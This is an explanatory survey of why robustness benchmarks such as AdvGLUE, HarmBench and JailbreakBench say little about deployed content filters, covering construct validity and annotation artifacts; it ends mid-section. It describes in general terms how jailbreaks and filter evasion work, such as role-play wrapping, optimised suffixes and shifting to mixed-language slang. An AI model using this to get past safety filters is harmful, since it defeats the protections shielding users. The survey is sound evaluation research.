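# Limits of benchmark datasets for claims about adversarial robustness in deployment

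## What is adversarial robustness, and how do benchmarks measure it?

Adversarial robustness is a language system's ability to keep behaving correctly when an opponent chooses the inputs. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed dataset with a task and a scoring rule, so that they can compare many systems. Developers and buyers often treat the scores as evidence about deployed systems.

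Suppose a company runs a chat assistant behind a content filter, a small text classifier that blocks incoming messages it labels as harmful. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call filtering the most widely used defence in production. The vendor reports that the filter passed a published robustness test, keeping 85% accuracy on text that researchers had altered to fool classifiers. But the company wants to know whether the filter will withstand the assistant's users, a few of whom will spend an evening trying to get a message past it.

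### The basic terms, with a worked example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a trained model misclassifies it or otherwise misbehaves. This is close to the glossary definition in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The modification is called a perturbation. In text, it might be a synonym swap or a misspelling such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". In images, it can be too faint for anyone to see. Changes to text are rarely invisible, so attacks on text typically have to preserve the sentence's meaning instead, as *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) explains.

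A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. For the filter, one threat model might describe a teenager who sees only whether a message went through and gives up after twenty tries. Another might describe a group that has its own copy of the filter and can test a million variants in private before sending one. Researchers call the teenager's access black-box and the group's access white-box. A filter may well stop the teenager but not the group, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without a threat model.

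Robust accuracy is the share of test items a system still gets right after an attack has tried to change each one. For example, a filter that blocks nine of ten harmful requests before any attack has an ordinary accuracy of 90% on those requests. An attacker then rewrites all ten. Three of the nine that the filter used to block now get through, as does the one it had already missed. The filter still blocks six, so its robust accuracy is 60%.

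The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals judged to have been met. If a filter blocks nine of ten harmful requests and an attacker then gets three of those nine through, the ASR is 3/9, or about 33%. Counting every harmful request that got past the filter, including the one it never blocked, gives 4/10, or 40%. Both figures are defensible, so researchers have to state which one they report. Repeated attempts add another choice. If the attacker sends five versions of one request and one works, the success rate is 100% when counted by goal and 20% when counted by attempt.

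The general formula for robust accuracy, in Wang, Wang and Yang's notation, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D'}[f(x')=y']$$

that is, the expected share of correct answers when the model $f$ receives inputs $x'$, with correct labels $y'$, from a distribution $D'$ that differs from the one it was trained on. Most of the difficulty sits in $D'$. In a benchmark it is whatever mix of altered texts the makers happened to produce. What the company cares about is the deployment distribution: the mix of inputs, attacks included, that its filter will receive in use.

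### Altering items from standard datasets

Robustness benchmarks for language systems fall into two families. The older family alters items from datasets that researchers built to test systems on ordinary language tasks. Five of these datasets appear repeatedly.

| Dataset | Task | Where the text came from |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Decide whether a sentence is positive or negative (67,349 training sentences) | Movie reviews |
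| IMDB | Decide whether a whole review is positive or negative (50,000 labelled reviews) | User reviews on the Internet Movie Database |
| AG News | Sort a news item into one of four topics | Headlines and short descriptions of online news articles |
| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither (392,702 training pairs) | First sentences from several genres of written and spoken English; second sentences by crowdworkers |
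| SQuAD | Answer a question by picking out a span of a paragraph (107,785 questions) | Wikipedia paragraphs; questions by crowdworkers |

The family began with SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. By 2017 the best system had an F1 score of 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people. F1 gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, doubted that the systems understood what they read, so they tested them by adding a distractor sentence to the end of each paragraph. In one paragraph, the quarterback John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. They added a sentence about a "Quarterback Jeff Dean" who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading model then changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

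A program drafted each distractor sentence. It replaced the question's nouns and adjectives with antonyms and its names and numbers with similar ones, invented a fake answer of the right type, and used about fifty hand-written rules to turn the altered question and fake answer into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and discarded any sentence that was still ungrammatical or that contradicted the true answer. For each question, the attack tried up to five of these sentences on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

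Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on a sample of 1,000 questions. Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but Jia and Liang attribute much of that drop to ordinary mistakes, which are more likely to count when the worst of several trials is kept. When they added one randomly chosen distractor instead, human scores dropped by only 3.4 points, and the models averaged 46.6, about ten points higher than under the full attack. Both attacks used the same dataset, models and pool of sentences, and differed only in whether the attacker could try several sentences and keep the most damaging one. Another attack, which could also read the models' answer probabilities and add gibberish, lowered the average for four of the models to 6.7.

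Later benchmarks in this family cover more tasks and more kinds of perturbation. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, which applies 14 attack methods to five tasks, including SST-2 and MNLI. One method misspells the words that matter most to a model's prediction, and another replaces such words with synonyms. Others paraphrase whole sentences, or add a random web address or the phrase "and true is true". The team generated altered texts against three models, kept those that fooled all three, and had human annotators check the labels. ELECTRA, a strong language model of the time, averaged 93.16 on the original tasks and 41.69 on the altered ones.

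AdvGLUE is a static test, with all 4,978 of its items fixed in advance. Jia and Liang's main attack was already a simple adaptive attack, because it chose its distractor based on the model's responses. Vendors can run static tests cheaply and anyone can repeat them, which is probably why figures like the filter's 85% tend to come from static tests.

### Sending harmful requests to chat models

From 2023, researchers turned their attention to chat models, and the test changed. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as one for instructions for a phishing campaign, and attackers try to get an answer anyway. Researchers call an input that achieves this a jailbreak. A harmful-prompt benchmark is a list of requests that the model should refuse. Testers either send these requests unchanged or use them as the starting point for attacks.

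A typical run has three steps. An attack method turns each listed request into one or more test prompts, for example by wrapping it in a role-play or adding a string of characters that an optimiser has found. The chat model replies to each. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, then decides whether the reply does what the request asked. In Mazeika and colleagues' notation, an attack method $g$ that produces $N$ test prompts $x_i$ for a harmful behaviour $y$ has, against a model $f$, the success rate

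$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum c(f_T(x_i),y)$$

where $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's reply, cut off after $T$ tokens (word fragments), and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. With a classifier, a tester can compare the output with a known label. Here the output is free text, and the score is only as good as $c$.

Four datasets dominate. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, is a list of 520 harmful requests that a language model wrote, and *Intent Laundering* (2026) found more than 45% of its entries to be near-identical. (The name invites confusion, because Chen and colleagues had used it in 2022, as Advbench, for a collection of security-related classification tasks.)

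HarmBench followed in February 2024 with 510 behaviours, 400 of them text-only and 110 paired with an image. Its developers had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary as a guide to write the behaviours by hand. A hundred of the behaviours include background material, such as a profile of a specific voter the model is asked to mislead, so that a search engine would be little help in carrying them out.

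StrongREJECT is smaller, with 313 requests in six categories, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods. About 70% are new and the rest come from earlier collections. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, kept only requests that the major providers' models refused at the time and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. Unlike a plain ASR, their scoring rule grades how specific and convincing a reply is, whereas most earlier tests recorded only a yes or a no.

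*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful behaviours, 55% of them original, and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic. For instance, a request for a business model for a fake charity is paired with one for a description of businesses that have illegally used donations. The harmless requests guard against cheating by refusing everything, which would give a model an attack success rate of zero but make it useless.

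These lists share material. AdvBench is the source of 18% of JailbreakBench's harmful behaviours and 10% of StrongREJECT's requests, and Mazeika and colleagues modelled 200 of HarmBench's behaviours on AdvBench and a related competition dataset. Good results on all four are therefore weaker evidence of a chat model's robustness than good results on four independent tests. Vassilev and colleagues still listed all four in 2025 among the public benchmarks for susceptibility to jailbreaks, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents HarmBench as a standardised benchmark for the field.

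*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that, since the move to chat models, researchers have been studying problems that are less clearly defined than the old ones, harder to solve and harder still to evaluate. Its case is strong at least on definition. People seldom dispute whether a filter mislabelled a movie review, but Chao and colleagues concede that the field has no standard definition of a valid jailbreak.

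### Finding a flaw, comparing systems, certifying a system

How much these weaknesses matter depends on how the score is used. They matter least when the goal is to find a flaw in a model. If a person reads an altered text correctly and the model gets it wrong, the flaw exists, however odd or unrepresentative the dataset is. Jia and Liang used SQuAD in this way. They needed to show that the misleading sentences they added to Wikipedia paragraphs did not mislead people, and the human scores largely showed this. Their finding did not depend on such sentences appearing in ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs.

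Benchmarks are most often used to compare systems. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automated evaluations as increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare AI capabilities. A fair comparison needs the same items, the same scoring and an equally serious attack on every system, and for some years research on chat models largely lacked these. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. They also found that the length of reply the tester lets the model generate, which nobody had standardised, could change the ASR by up to 30%. JailbreakBench's public leaderboard partly addresses this problem by listing, for each result, the attacker's access to the model and the average number of queries the attack needed.

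Testing every defence with equally serious attacks is harder. Testers often craft prompts against an undefended model and replay them against a defended one. Chao and colleagues point out that this gives only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate, since an attacker who studied the defence might do much better. A defence can therefore rank first only because nobody has yet attacked it properly.

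Certifying a system for use requires by far the most evidence, and the company with the filter wants certification. It wants a claim that covers its own traffic and attacks its users have yet to invent, but the 85% is an average over altered texts that somebody else chose. Evaders do not draw their attacks from that set. Once one of them finds a rewording that works, they can send it repeatedly and share it with others, so the average does not limit the damage. The company would first have to ask whether the score is evidence about resistance to evasion at all, which is a question of construct validity.

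Vassilev and colleagues argue that defences should be judged by how well they withstand unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones. New defences often look very powerful, then fail quickly against a type of attack their designers had not considered. They also cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of showing an undesired behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, and no list of failed attacks can rule that prompt out. They still recommend testing before release because it closes off many routes of attack and can make attacks too expensive for most attackers. In high-stakes settings, they advise organisations to consider measures beyond adversarial testing.

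NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice that introduced draft guidance, takes a similar view. It says that well-run evaluations can inform procurement and are useful when time, expertise or money is short, but that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". NIST (2026) has since proposed a separate framework for assessing real-world impact, TEVV-Athlon, which evaluators are meant to adapt to the application. For the filter, that would mean at least testing it on the company's own messages, with people trying to get past it.

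## What must be true for a benchmark score to support a claim about deployment?

The vendor's 85% is a proportion of test items. Using it to support the claim "this filter resists evasion" takes an argument, because nobody can measure resistance to evasion directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the property that people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for personality tests, which similarly try to measure properties that can't be observed directly.

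### From anxiety tests to language models

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use "construct" for an attribute that a tester supposes people have and expects their test results to reflect. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for a tester who only wants to predict sweaty palms. A tester who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The tester could check whether high scorers also strike their friends as tense, whether anxious patients score higher than other people, and whether the scores are unrelated to social class and career plans. No single result is enough, so the tester has to build the case from many of them.

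Cronbach and Meehl argue that the construct is needed because counsellors have to predict how someone will behave in new situations, for which nobody has checked the test. They rarely need to predict something as specific as sweaty palms. The company with the filter also has to predict how the filter will behave in situations for which nobody has checked the benchmark.

Computer scientists took up this tradition late. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, urged them to distinguish a construct from its operationalisation, the procedure used to measure it. One of their examples is COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Police arrest some innocent people and never learn of many crimes, so a score that predicts arrests well may still predict crime badly. Jacobs and Wallach also insist that validity is a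 matter of degree.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that benchmarks such as GLUE look like "samples of convenience", built from whatever their makers could easily get. Researchers were treating good results on GLUE, the collection of tasks from which AdvGLUE later took its items, as progress towards general language understanding. Raji and colleagues compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that supposedly holds everything in the world. Calling a model "robust" without specifying an attacker is a similarly broad claim, since it covers every attack anyone might think of.

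### The parts of construct validity

Researchers break construct validity into parts that they can check separately. Jacobs and Wallach describe most of the parts in the table, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds ecological validity. The examples are about the company's filter.

| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the test look plausible at first sight? | Someone who opens the test file and finds film reviews with typos will doubt that it tests a filter for harmful messages. |
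| Content validity | Do the items cover everything important about the property? | A test made only of misspellings and synonym swaps leaves out code words, role-play and other languages. |
| Ecological validity | Do the test conditions resemble the setting of use? | The test sends single messages, while the company's users can spread a request over ten. |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict what happens later? | Filters with higher scores should let fewer harmful messages through in the months after launch. |
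| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other measures of the same property? | Filters that do well on the test should also do well against hired attackers. |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores differ from measures of other properties? | If the test ranks filters exactly as ordinary accuracy does, it may not measure robustness at all. |

The company would most like to have predictive evidence, but this is hard to collect because somebody has to use other means to find the harmful messages that the filter did not flag.

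Convergent evidence is easier to get but also easier to misread. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with unvalidated measures can give a false sense of security. Two risk scores that both count arrests will agree with each other and share the same error. Robustness tests that borrow each other's prompts can also agree while sharing an error.

Ecological validity is particularly hard to achieve with harmful content. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that, in hate speech, whether a remark is harmful or protected expression can depend on who is speaking and to whom. Test items usually omit this context and include only the remark.

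### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies this way of thinking to attack success rates. It describes three steps from a vague aim, such as finding out whether a system is safe, to a number.

The first step is to define the concept. The result is what they call a probabilistic threat model, which has three components: success criteria $s$, which settle which replies count as undesirable; a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of the goals that attackers pursue; and conditions $\mathcal{C}$, which cover what attackers know, can use and may do. For an attack $\tau$ that gets one attempt per goal against a system $L$, these fix a quantity

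$$\alpha = \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[s(L(\tau(x)),x)=1\right]$$

that is, the probability that the attack succeeds on a goal $x$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. Nobody can observe $\alpha$ directly. The second step is therefore to turn the definition into a procedure, with a judge standing in for $s$ and a list of prompts standing in for $\mathcal{D}$. The third step is to run it, which yields the ASR.

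The ASR is therefore an estimate of $\alpha$. The two can differ by chance, and using more prompts reduces that error. They can also differ because some prompts are not really harmful or because the judge misclassifies replies, and adding more prompts of the same sort does not fix either problem.

The definition of an undesirable reply can also be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that counts a reply as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A team using this definition could measure $\alpha$ perfectly without learning anything about safety.

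They use a clinical trial to explain when two attack success rates are comparable. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% of those on the standard one are alive after three years. That is decent evidence for the new treatment. If the 65% were measured after two years and the 40% after three, the comparison would be invalid however many patients took part. Studies of attacks often make this kind of mistake, for instance by giving one attack hundreds of attempts per goal and another a single attempt.

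Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that comparing the two quantities $\alpha$ makes sense for the claim in question. The second, measurement validity, requires each ASR to be a valid measurement of its own $\alpha$. Suppose one vendor reports an ASR of 5% for attackers who see only whether a message went through, and another reports 12% for attackers who have a copy of the filter. The second filter may well be stronger, but we can't tell from these figures because they differ in $\mathcal{C}$.

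They discuss comparisons between systems and between attacks, but the reasoning also applies to the company's problem. The company has one filter and a benchmark estimate of one $\alpha$ for it, but wants a different $\alpha$, the one for its own users, with their own goals and conditions.

### Why a clean result may say nothing about deployment

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, formalizes this gap between test and deployment. Let $Q$ be the distribution of inputs in the test and $P$ the distribution in deployment. Let $h(x)$ equal 1 if input $x$ leads to harm and 0 otherwise. The test is informative about $\mathbb{E}_Q[h]$, the expected rate of harm under $Q$, but the company needs to know $\mathbb{E}_P[h]$, the expected rate under $P$.

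Suppose that testers draw 520 inputs independently from $Q$, as many as AdvBench contains, and see no harm. They can say with 95% confidence that $\mathbb{E}_Q[h]$ is below 0.57%. This bound puts no limit on $\mathbb{E}_P[h]$, because the failures may all lie in a region that is very rare in the test but very common in use.

An example with two regions is enough to show this. For simplicity, suppose that every message is harmful, so the filter should block them all, and that its failure rate within each region is the same in the test as in deployment.

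| | Plain English | Slang that mixes two languages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test messages ($Q$) | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Share of messages in use ($P$) | 70% | 30% |
| Messages the filter lets through | 0% | 50% |

Under $Q$ the failure rate is 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.05%. A run of 520 messages has a 77% chance of producing no failures, and the testers' bound of 0.57% is correct. Under $P$ the failure rate is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, which is 300 times as high. If the test had contained no mixed-language messages, the company would have learned nothing about the failure rate on them, even from five million messages without a failure.

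The missing piece is an assumption that links the two distributions. The simplest is a limit on how much more common any kind of message is in use than in the test. If $P(x)$ is never more than $M$ times $Q(x)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h] \le M\,\mathbb{E}_Q[h]$$

With $M = 2$, the testers' 0.57% would give a bound of about 1.15% in deployment, which a buyer could use. In the example, $M$ is 300, and 300 times 0.57% is more than 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. No finite $M$ exists for a region that the test leaves out.

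Hardly anyone knows $M$ for a real system. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between people and chat models. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This difference may matter less than it seems, because the queries are a sample of ordinary use and attacks ought to look different from that. The relevant comparison is with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

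A high benchmark score could also be evidence about quite different messages in deployment, if a single underlying property made the filter succeed on both. Kaur calls this structural generalisation, and it is essentially what Cronbach and Meehl's counsellor relies on. Whether such a property exists is an empirical question.

### Attackers choose the distribution

Any machine-learning system can encounter inputs in use that differ from its test data, a problem known as distribution shift. The shift usually has nothing to do with the system's weaknesses. Slang changes and new topics come up whichever filter the company buys. In that case, the company can test the filter on a sample of last month's messages and expect next month's to be fairly similar.

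Attackers break this expectation because they choose $P$ after seeing how the system behaves. In the example, 30% of harmful messages mixed two languages simply because some users write that way. Once evaders notice that such messages get through half the time, more of them will write that way on purpose. If all of them do, the failure rate rises from 15% to 50%, although nobody has touched the filter. What the company faces is closer to

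$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_P[h]$$

the highest failure rate that attackers can bring about by choosing among the distributions $\mathcal{P}$ open to them.

Sampling recent traffic also helps less against attackers than against ordinary distribution shift, because attackers adapt. If the company retrains the filter on a month of mixed-language messages, attackers whose method stops working will look for another, leaving the company with a sample of attacks that the filter can already handle.

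Still, attackers cannot choose just any distribution. Searching for a weak region takes time, skill and attempts, and a teenager who gives up after twenty tries may never find one. The threat model limits $\mathcal{P}$. A test could in principle support a claim such as "few attackers with this much access and this many attempts will get through", but not the unqualified claim that "the filter is robust".

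### How often benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues examined how much of this work benchmark makers do. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language model benchmarks reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522. A team of 29 experts then reviewed those by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring, and the claims its makers drew from the results.

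Most articles (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Definitions of alignment targets such as "harmlessness" were often contested. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers counted even the mere suggestion that a benchmark's design captured users' intentions better.

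The findings on sampling are the most relevant to the argument about $Q$ and $P$. In 12.3% of cases the makers took all their items from readily available datasets, and in another 27.0% they took some of them that way. The bound of 0.57% assumed that testers draw at random from a known $Q$. When items come from whatever was available, it is hard to say what $Q$ is, so even the modest claim about the test distribution becomes doubtful. For content validity, Cronbach and Meehl asked testers to define a universe of items and then sample from it systematically.

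Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the review's papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524, which is moderate on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. "Contested" is a judgement call, so the 47.8% is best read as "about half". Whether a paper reports a statistical test is probably easier to agree on. The review also covers language-model benchmarks of every kind and excludes those that companies released without peer review, so its percentages describe general habits in the field rather than failure rates for robustness tests.

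### Does a single property lie behind the scores?

Several studies from 2026 try to measure construct validity by analysing the scores of many models together. They concern the second kind of link, the underlying property that would let results from one set of messages apply to another.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows how easily such an analysis can mislead. The thesis applied a standard method for finding hidden factors to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, mostly of reasoning. The method produced one dominant "ability", which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared but was largely a stand-in for model size. The thesis covers no safety benchmarks, but a robustness ranking may also be partly a ranking by size.

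In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including tests of safety. After dropping eight benchmarks for technical reasons, they checked whether tests of the same concept ranked the models alike. Tests of reasoning or knowledge mostly did, but tests of refusal often did not, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. Two refusal tests may therefore agree partly because both use a language model as the judge. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the tests are badly made, because safety may consist of several properties that need not vary together.

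Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HELM Safety, a suite of safety tests from Stanford. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, still separated the models.

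They then took the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items, hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best predictions used three numbers per model: one for direct requests, one for requests with background material and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Their error (log-loss, where lower is better) was 0.258, clearly better than the 0.322 from the best method using one number per model. One number, with allowances for how hard each item is, should have been enough if only a tendency to refuse mattered. The copyright items differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model has memorised it. Without the copyright items, separating the other two kinds still helped, but only slightly.

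This counts against reading HarmBench as a measure of one thing, though it does not show that its parts are unrelated. Models that refused direct requests also tended to refuse requests with background material, with a correlation of 0.785 between the two estimated tendencies. The results depend on HELM's scoring, in which two language models grade each reply, and Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's own judge.

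Some evidence does suggest that resistance to different kinds of attack reflects a general robustness. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72, after controlling for general knowledge, between resistance to jailbreaks and scores on AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks. But the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, and the two measures overlap in what they cover. For now, the company would be unwise to assume that a filter that resists one kind of attack will resist others.

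### What a flawed benchmark can still do

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that the systematic lack of construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". This criticism is fair when applied to sweeping claims, but too strong as a general verdict. Raji and colleagues, who made much of the original case against general benchmarks, did not deny that these benchmarks were useful.

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt attacks that serve as an "existence proof" from their criticism. A failure that a tester can reproduce, such as those caused by Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, is real regardless of what the test items represent. Kaur adds that a test that never elicits a certain output provides almost no evidence that the model cannot produce it, no matter how long the test is.

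A test can also be useful for detecting the effect of a meaningful intervention, even when it is unsuitable as a broad label (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). If the vendor retrains the filter to cope with misspellings and runs the same test again, the difference in scores shows whether the retraining worked on the misspellings in the test.

The company could use the vendor's result in a similar way. A score of 85% means the filter got 15% of the altered texts wrong. The company can ask for those texts, check which ones its users might write, and try similar ones on the filter before signing.

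## How do biased or mislabelled datasets distort robustness scores?

If the company reads the texts counted as the filter's errors, it may find some that the filter classified correctly and the benchmark mislabelled. The filter could also have got some of the 85% right only because something in the wording gave the label away. These cases are harder to notice, since few people check the items a system got right.

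An annotation artifact is a pattern, created by the way people built the dataset, that lets a model guess the label without doing the task. Researchers have studied artifacts most closely in natural language inference (NLI), the task behind MNLI. Each NLI example has two sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if it contradicts the premise, and neutral otherwise.

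### How crowdworkers leave clues

MNLI extended an earlier dataset, SNLI, whose premises are captions of photographs. In both, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one for each label (entailment, neutral and contradiction). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found signs that the workers had used shortcuts to write hypotheses quickly. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction adds a negation (she is not taking money for them), and the neutral hypothesis adds a motive (she is providing for her family). Across the dataset, words such as "nobody" and "never" are strong signs of contradiction, and long hypotheses tend to be neutral. The workers' instructions probably contributed. Their example of entailment turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors",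 and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most closely tied to entailment in SNLI.

To test how informative such clues are, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier to predict labels from the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MNLI it reached 53.9%, against 35.4% for the most common label.

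Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten NLI datasets with a neural network. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, scoring 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. It scored 86.6% on one dataset that a program had generated from templates, above the best published result of 80.6%. Crowdworkers are therefore not the only source of artifacts, although the largest relative gains were on the two datasets whose hypotheses crowdworkers wrote.

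Models don't necessarily guess labels just because they could, so Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" items, which their word-counting classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 87.6% on the easy part of MNLI and 64.1% on the hard part. This gap probably overstates the role of artifacts, since some hard items are likely to be hard for other reasons too. The 64.1% score is also far above chance, so the model was doing at least some of the task.

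### Shared words and familiar writers

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined a clue that involves both the premise and the hypothesis. When every word of a hypothesis in the MNLI training set also appears in the premise, the label is entailment in 2,158 examples and something else in only 261. A model could therefore do well by checking for shared words, without working out who did what to whom.

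The HANS test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates, half of which follow the rule and half of which break it. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, even though it uses the same words. Four models trained on MNLI, including Google's BERT, then one of the strongest available, answered "entailment" for nearly every pair. Their accuracy on pairs that break the rule was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT got 39% of these pairs right when they involved a phrase like "the actor and the doctor", but none when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object.

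Models can also learn the habits of individual writers, and a handful of people often write most of a crowdsourced dataset. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found that BERT could identify that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8. They then trained BERT without the questions of five less prolific writers and tested it on those questions. Across five such groups of writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size.

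Those writers may have asked harder questions, but much of the difficulty came from the model's unfamiliarity with their writing. Geva and colleagues ran a similar test with the most prolific writers and moved up to 30% of a writer's questions into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points. It hardly rose on MNLI, which has 380 writers and about 400,000 examples. Where the effect exists, a random split into training and test data overstates how well a system will handle text by people who wrote none of its training data, which is true of all the users whose text the company filters.

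### The same checks on current models

These audits are old, and the models they tested are no longer considered strong. But researchers who train BERT on MNLI today get the same result. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 84.6% accuracy on MNLI but only 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap wrongly suggests entailment. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) found that its fine-tuned baseline models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS. Small fine-tuned classifiers are still commonly used as filters, so these results remain relevant.

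Large language models depend less on such clues but are not free of them. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted the nouns from NLI items, which should make many of them unanswerable, and measured how much of each model's above-chance performance remained. On MNLI, Qwen3.8-27B kept 63% and GPT-4o kept 56%. Qwen's accuracy without the nouns was roughly 68%, compared with about 33% for guessing. A RoBERTa model (a successor to BERT) trained on MNLI kept 72%. It is unclear why the models did so well. The remaining words may reveal the label, or the models may have memorised test items that are widely available online, and some items can be answered without nouns. On ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool a model, the large models kept only 14% to 38%.

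Replacing crowdworkers with language models does not remove artifacts either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) had three language models write hypotheses, and classifiers given only these hypotheses could predict the labels well. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on the crowdworkers' sentences in SNLI, so the models may produce similar artifacts. The same problem could affect harmful-prompt benchmarks such as AdvBench, which a language model wrote.

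*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) is the audit closest to the company's problem. Fomin pooled 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and trained simple classifiers to tell the two kinds apart from a language model's internal activations. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. With the usual method, which mixes prompts from every dataset into both training and test data, AUC was 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing and trained on the others, AUC fell to 0.912. The drop was similar or larger with three other language models, reaching 0.165.

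Much of the 0.996 score seems to have come from recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so the source was often enough to label a prompt, and a separate classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. But the gap persisted on datasets that mix both kinds of prompt. Between 28% and 44% of the classifiers' most important features were useful only when particular datasets were in the training data. When a vendor reports near-perfect detection on a pooled benchmark, part of that score may come from the filter recognising prompts from familiar datasets such as AdvBench.

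### How one artifact can raise or lower a robustness score

The scores discussed so far are for unaltered text. When text is attacked, an artifact's effect on the score depends on whether the attack changes the artifact.

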